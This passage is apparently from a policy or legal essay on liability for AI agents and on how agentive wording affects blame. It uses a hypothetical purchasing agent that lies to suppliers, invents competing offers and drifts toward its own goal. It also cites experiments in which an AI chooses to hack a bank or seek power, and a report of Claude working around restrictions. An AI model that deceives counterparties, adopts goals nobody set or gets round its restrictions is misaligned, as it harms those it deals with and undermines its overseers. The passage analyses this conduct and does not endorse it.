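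Software is harder to arrest than a ship, which is in one harbour and usually worth a lot of money. An agent may have copies elsewhere, and a copy of a model that anyone can download would sell for little. Seizing the agent's funds looks more promising, provided the court can find them. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to have a stable legal address, perhaps through registration or a cryptographic identity. An unregistered agent would be the hardest to reach. *How to Count AIs* proposes making registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions and requiring businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it.

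### Could people hide behind the AI?

One objection is that owners would use these arrangements to avoid paying damages. A company could put a risky agent into an A-corp with little money, collect the profits, and let the A-corp go bankrupt when victims sued. This is a real risk because *How to Count AIs* favours limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested.

The paper replies that courts can already make owners pay personally in many cases, such as when they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners who tell an agent to do wrong remain liable, as do people who carelessly create a harmful AI. If these rules proved too weak, legislators could extend the owners' liability or remove its limit altogether. The register would also help victims find the owners. The paper argues that making an owner pay would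 deter nothing, and might be unfair, where nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm.

That last argument leaves out compensation. The supplier has lost 12,000 dollars whether or not anyone could have prevented the lie, and the owner chose to use the agent and profited from it. These are good reasons to make the owner bear the loss even if no reasonable precaution would have helped. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would protect the supplier better than a right to sue the owners, because a second lawsuit could easily cost more than 12,000 dollars.

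Gervais and Nay think the law can attribute an agent's conduct to its human principals and so achieve what AI personhood is supposed to achieve. That seems right for the shop, which is easy to find and has money, but attribution does not help when an agent's owner is dead or unknown. O'Keefe's proposal is less open to the objection than A-corps are, because it would give agents duties without limiting anyone else's liability.

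### One lie, several causes

The purchasing agent's lies could have different causes. The shop runs the agent and gives it tasks, so the shop is both deployer and user.

In the first version, the developer released an update in the sixth month. It had trained the new model to bargain harder, which also made the model more willing to bluff. In the second, the manager added an instruction: "Say whatever gets the price down." In the third, neither the developer nor the shop changed anything. The agent had saved a note that suppliers gave way fastest when it mentioned a competitor's offer. At first these offers were real, but later the agent began to invent them.

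In a fourth version, the agent has a new goal because its notes led it to treat big discounts as the measure of success. It now lies to get discounts on goods the shop doesn't need, and the shop's costs go up.

None of the three proposals was written with this shop in mind, so the table applies their rules to it.

| Why the agent lies | Ayres and Balkin | Ramakrishnan | *Acting with AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
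| The developer's update | Developer, if it tested the update carelessly; shop, if it should have noticed the lies | Developer, if a jury finds it careless | Developer, for letting the agent make such claims without a check |
| The manager's instruction | Shop, which the law presumes to have intended the lies; perhaps the developer, for not blocking them | Shop, for its own deceit; developer too, if a jury finds it careless | Shop, which approved the means; perhaps the developer too |
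| Neither, but the lies still serve to cut costs | Shop or developer, depending on what each should have foreseen | Developer, if a jury finds it careless | Developer, for letting the agent make such claims without a check |
| Neither, and the agent now pursues discounts for their own sake | Shop or developer, depending on what each should have foreseen | Developer, if a jury finds it careless | Developer alone, under strict product liability |

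The supplier's chances in the Ayres and Balkin column depend on which standard the court uses. They mention presumed intention, reasonable care and strict liability. Under the rule from *Ultramares*, the supplier would probably get nothing by claiming that the developer or the shop was careless. If the court presumed that the shop intended the lies, the supplier could sue for deceit and recover the money. Presuming intention would be easy after the manager's instruction, but much harder if the manager had no reason to expect dishonesty.

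Ramakrishnan's approach gives the supplier much the same claim against the developer in every row. The supplier has to show that the agent lied, that relying on the lie was reasonable, and that it lost money as a result. It doesn't need to know whether an update, an instruction or a note caused the lie, which helps greatly because the evidence is in other people's records. The developer can answer that it tested the agent carefully. It may also argue that relying on the email was unreasonable because an experienced supplier should know that buyers bluff about competing offers.

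*Acting with AI* gives the change after months of use less weight than the ladder argument would suggest. In the third version, the agent's log still connects the invented offers to cutting costs, so this remains collaborative planning. Only the fourth version counts as drift, because buying unnecessary goods at a discount does not cut costs. The shop is then no longer liable, and the supplier is left with a product liability claim that does not cover its loss. The agent's new goal therefore protects the shop and leaves the supplier worse off, even though the supplier received the same email.

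### Who pays, and what the victim must prove

The developer and the shop are the defendants throughout the table. Ascribing an intention to the agent never makes the agent itself liable, and in the first two rows it hardly changes how the loss is divided between the developer and the shop. It mostly changes the evidence a claimant needs. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, for example, the supplier can point to the agent's lie instead of having to find a mistake in its training.

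But an ascribed belief could decide whether anyone pays at all. Suppose the agent misread the date on an old email and took an expired offer to be current. It sends the same message, and the supplier loses the same 12,000 dollars. A human buyer who did this would have made a mistake rather than lied. If a court reads Ramakrishnan's duty strictly, the duty covers only the lie, and the supplier has no claim for the mistake.

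The court would then have to decide what the agent believed. It could start with the offers in the agent's records. An expert could rerun the same version of the agent without the old email. If the agent still claimed to have a competing offer, the misread date would not explain the claim. The agent's own account would be weak evidence, as Anthropic learned when it relied on what Claude said about being in a simulation. Ayres and Balkin would spare the court this inquiry by asking only how carefully people had behaved. But if they did so through negligence law, the rule on economic loss would probably leave the supplier without compensation, whether the agent had lied or made a mistake.

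Ascribed goals can also change who is liable, as the fourth row shows. A user seeking to escape liability under *Acting with AI* would have reason to argue that the agent had acquired its own aim, while a developer would have reason to argue that it was still pursuing the user's. The Future of Life Institute's bill would prevent defendants from using the agent's apparent intent as a defence, but would not stop a victim from using that intent as evidence that the model was defective.

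Developers hold much of the evidence for such ascriptions. The model bill would require them to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. *Acting with AI* would likewise let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging. Neither rule can provide evidence from a test that a developer chose not to run. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate the harm their models may cause. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability is not enough and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate the risks properly.

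## How describing AI as an agent affects whom people blame

One person might describe the purchasing agent's lie by saying that an AI agent decided to deceive a supplier, and another by saying that a shop used a program that sent a supplier false claims about a competitor's price. The first description might draw blame away from the people who chose the system's data, objectives and uses. For that to happen, the wording has to make people blame the AI more and, as a result, blame the shop or the developer less. The second effect doesn't follow from the first, because someone can blame two parties fully for the same harm.

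*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) called this an "accountability shift", and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises the possibility that companies will evade blame by pointing to their AI "agent". *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation Brookings, raises the same concern about legislation. If officials write in a policy that "AI makes a decision", readers may lose sight of the difference between a system producing an output and an institution choosing to act on it. Brookings would reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and use verbs such as "score" and "rank" for machines. Officials would name the contractor that runs a face-matching program and the developer that trained it, rather than write that AI verifies identity.

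Brookings argues that wording moves responsibility away from institutions, but offers no experiment to support this. The research it cites shows that people treat computers socially even when they know better, and that realistic voices and named personas increase trust, which is different from blame. This lack of evidence is common in the field. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of human-like chatbots and found little empirical work that supported concrete advice on governance.

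### Changing the words

Wording affects blame when the subject is a person. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, some people read that Mrs Smith had toppled a candle and ignited a tablecloth, while others read that the candle had toppled and the tablecloth had ignited. The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team later replicated the result.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tried something similar with an AI. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of the 122 who finished and remembered the story. In the story, a language model called "Dr. A.I." gave dangerous health advice that put many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the grammatical agent, and the other presented it as an instrument. The students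 rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100. Petersen and Almor predicted that the agent version would make students hold the AI more responsible and the company less, and that it would most affect students with little experience of AI.

The average ratings did not differ between the versions. Overall, the company averaged 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43. Differences appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version (p = 0.032), while those with more experience did not. Students held the company less responsible in the agent version, and this effect was stronger among those with more experience.

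The result for the company is the most direct support for Brookings' claim, but it is weak evidence. Most of the students had very little experience with AI, so even the "experienced" ones had limited expertise. The two versions also differed in their use of active and passive sentences, which makes it hard to tell whether readers were reacting to the AI's apparent agency or to the company's place in the sentence. A related effect has failed to replicate. Factory workers found a robot more human-like when its description called it Paul and said it waited patiently, but technology students did not.

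An earlier experiment by Epstein, Levine and colleagues, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), found a different pattern. It described an art-generating AI to some participants as a tool that an artist used, and to others as an artist in its own right. People who read the second description gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The agent language therefore moved responsibility from the user towards the developer, whether the artwork sold well or led to a fine for breach of copyright. In the second description the AI also did more on its own, so the change may not be due to vocabulary alone.

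Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for real-life failures, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average they gave 40 per cent to the programmers, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind a person saw in the AI, its share rose by about 4 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3. The programmers' share did not change reliably. These are correlations, and because the shares had to add up to 100, a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. In a later experiment, Joo made the AI seem more like a person by giving it a name, a dog and a favourite film, which is a much stronger cue than writing that it "decided" something.

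Participants in the study *Intelligence brings responsibility* mostly described an AI assistant as a tool but still held it partly responsible.

### Changing what the AI does

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), the most detailed of these studies, varied the AI's conduct and kept the vocabulary much the same. Nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States took part in five experiments about a fictional bank robbery, in which a man uses a popular AI system that hacks hundreds of accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

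In the first experiment, Henry only asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose hacking as the method. The 50 participants rated the AI higher than Henry on causality (80 to 42), blame (78 to 45) and foreseeability (68 to 38). They also thought the loss more likely to have happened without Henry (38) than without the AI (16). The gaps were 0.78 standard deviations for causality, 0.66 for blame, 0.69 for foreseeability and 0.60 for whether the loss would have happened anyway. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

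The next experiment varied how much the AI chose for itself, and a later one added the developer. Each cell in the table gives the average causality rating, followed by the average blame rating.

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not in the story |
| User asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not in the story |
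| AI chose both the aim and the hack | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | Not in the story |
| User ordered the hack; developer had ignored its own test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| User asked for money and the AI chose to hack; developer had not tested properly | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

The first row shows why studies should ask about causality and blame separately. Participants thought an AI following orders had contributed substantially to the loss, but they blamed it much less. The gap between Henry and the AI was 0.52 standard deviations for causality and 0.96 for blame. Similarly, people can say that a wet floor caused a fall without blaming the floor. So a high causal rating for an AI does not show that people are excusing anyone.

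The second and third rows bear on the ladder argument. In the third story, Henry only told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI began to seek power on its own account. A user has a much better excuse when the AI has adopted a new aim than when it has found a surprising way to achieve the user's aim. Yet the participants rated the two cases almost identically. With about 50 people per story, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it showed no sign of a large one. If jurors think the same way, a user may gain little by proving that an agent's goal had changed.

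People also judged humans more harshly than machines for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked Henry for money and Henry chose to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same choice.

#### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado report that introducing the developer lowered people's ratings of the user but not of the AI. Between the second and fifth rows, Henry's causality rating fell from 51 to 38 and his blame rating from 50 to 36, both statistically significant drops. The AI's ratings fell by about 6 and 5 points, and neither drop was significant. One reading is that people divide responsibility between the two humans but judge the machine separately.

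The data do not fully support that reading. When tested directly, Henry's ratings did not fall significantly more than the AI's for causality, blame or foreseeability. The comparison also uses people recruited for separate experiments, and the stories they read differed in other ways. In the fifth row, Henry had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him. When he had ordered the hack himself, adding the developer did not significantly change his ratings for causality or blame.

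The ratings of the developer are more informative. In the fifth row, participants blamed the developer more than the AI, although the story said that the AI had taken the initiative and decided autonomously to hack the bank. Agent language evidently doesn't prevent people from blaming a company when they know what the company did wrong. But the first three stories never mentioned a developer, so participants had no opportunity to blame one. News reports that describe only what "the AI" did likewise give readers no developer to blame.

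#### Splitting the AI into parts

In the last experiment, a language model interpreted Henry's request and planned the hack, and an "agentic tool" carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 for causality and the language model 69, with a similar gap for blame. Both gaps were fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and disappeared when Henry had ordered the hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people give more weight to whatever acts closest to the harm, as they do when two humans are involved.

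In a real agent, it would often be a mistake to blame the component that carries out an action, because that component may be ordinary software, while the choice to hack comes from the language model. The more technical description did not shift blame back to the user either. Henry's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 in the story that treated the AI as a single thing. This comparison is also between separate groups of participants, but it suggests that a technically precise description will not protect accountability unless it also mentions what people did.

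### What happens to the machine's share

A court cannot order an AI to pay damages, so jurors who would like to assign it fault have to assign that fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied whom they choose. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases. In one, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

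In the first round, 36 per cent of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them assigned it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and declined to blame the company because it was not directly involved in the deletion. Brookings worries about this same reasoning. Another assigned the AI 35 per cent of the fault but added that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

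One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Moving the AI's share to the deployer would have raised the deployer's share to 55 per cent. Instead, the participant raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, and lowered the deployer's to 30. Where courts deduct the victim's share from the damages, this change would reduce the compensation for a 100,000-dollar loss from 90,000 to 75,000 dollars.

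Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user once the AI was off the list. Much of this may be arithmetic, since someone who keeps the other parties' shares in the same proportions has to raise all of those shares. After allowing for that, 26 of 95 answers still moved extra fault to the victim or the user. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of these people may just have changed their minds.

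Blaming the AI correlated only weakly with how far participants thought AI systems could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11), and neither correlation was reliably different from zero. This seems to conflict with Joo's result, but Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems that people use every day. People may also be able to blame a machine for failing to take care, as some participants did, without having any view about its mind.

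These studies record how people judge short descriptions of events. They cannot show who ought to be responsible, as Epstein and colleagues say of their own results. If most people thought the deceived supplier had been gullible, that would not make the shop innocent. The studies also don't predict verdicts very well, because real jurors hear witnesses, listen to lawyers on both sides and argue with one another, and many cases never reach a jury. Still, Carro and Lagnado note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so these intuitions could matter there.

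### What avoiding goal talk can hide

Brookings' vocabulary suits a face-matching program, whose operators can specify the error rate they will accept, better than it suits the purchasing agent. If the shop's manager reads that the system generated 200 emails in a month and that nine contained an inaccurate price, this sounds like an ordinary error rate, and the shop might add a program that checks prices. A manager who read instead that the agent lies when suppliers refuse a discount would know when to expect the next lie, and that blocking false prices might lead the agent to invent something else, such as a deadline.

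The second report makes it harder for the shop to escape blame, because anyone who receives it and leaves the agent running has ignored a foreseeable pattern of conduct. The same applies to developers. Anthropic described goal-directed behaviour when it reported that Claude usually worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A bare list of the web requests might have hidden what the incidents had in common.

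Carro and Lagnado's results offer some indirect support. Participants rated the developer 81 for foreseeability when its own tests had revealed that the AI could attack banks, and 62 when it had not tested properly. They blamed the developer about equally in both cases, so a developer would avoid little blame by choosing not to test properly. But the two stories also differed in what Henry had asked for, and none of the experiments tested whether people overlook a pattern when a report avoids words such as "lie" and "want". The case for this risk therefore rests on argument, as does Brookings' case for the opposite risk.

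Brookings also says that AI systems do not choose their objectives. That is true of a program that scores loan applications, but an agent may pursue an objective that nobody specified, for example after losing a rule from its notes. If legislators assume that people choose every objective, they might not require anyone to watch for objectives that nobody chose.

A sentence can ascribe a goal to the agent and still name the people responsible, as in "The shop kept using a purchasing agent that had begun to lie for discounts." In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgement of an AI system blamed the system less. But this may be because people who already held humans responsible were more likely to mention them. A better test would give readers four versions of one incident, varying whether the company is named and whether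 the AI is described as having a goal. If naming the company affected blame much more than ascribing a goal to the AI, lawmakers could concentrate on requiring reports to identify who built the agent and who deployed it, and to include what each of them knew.
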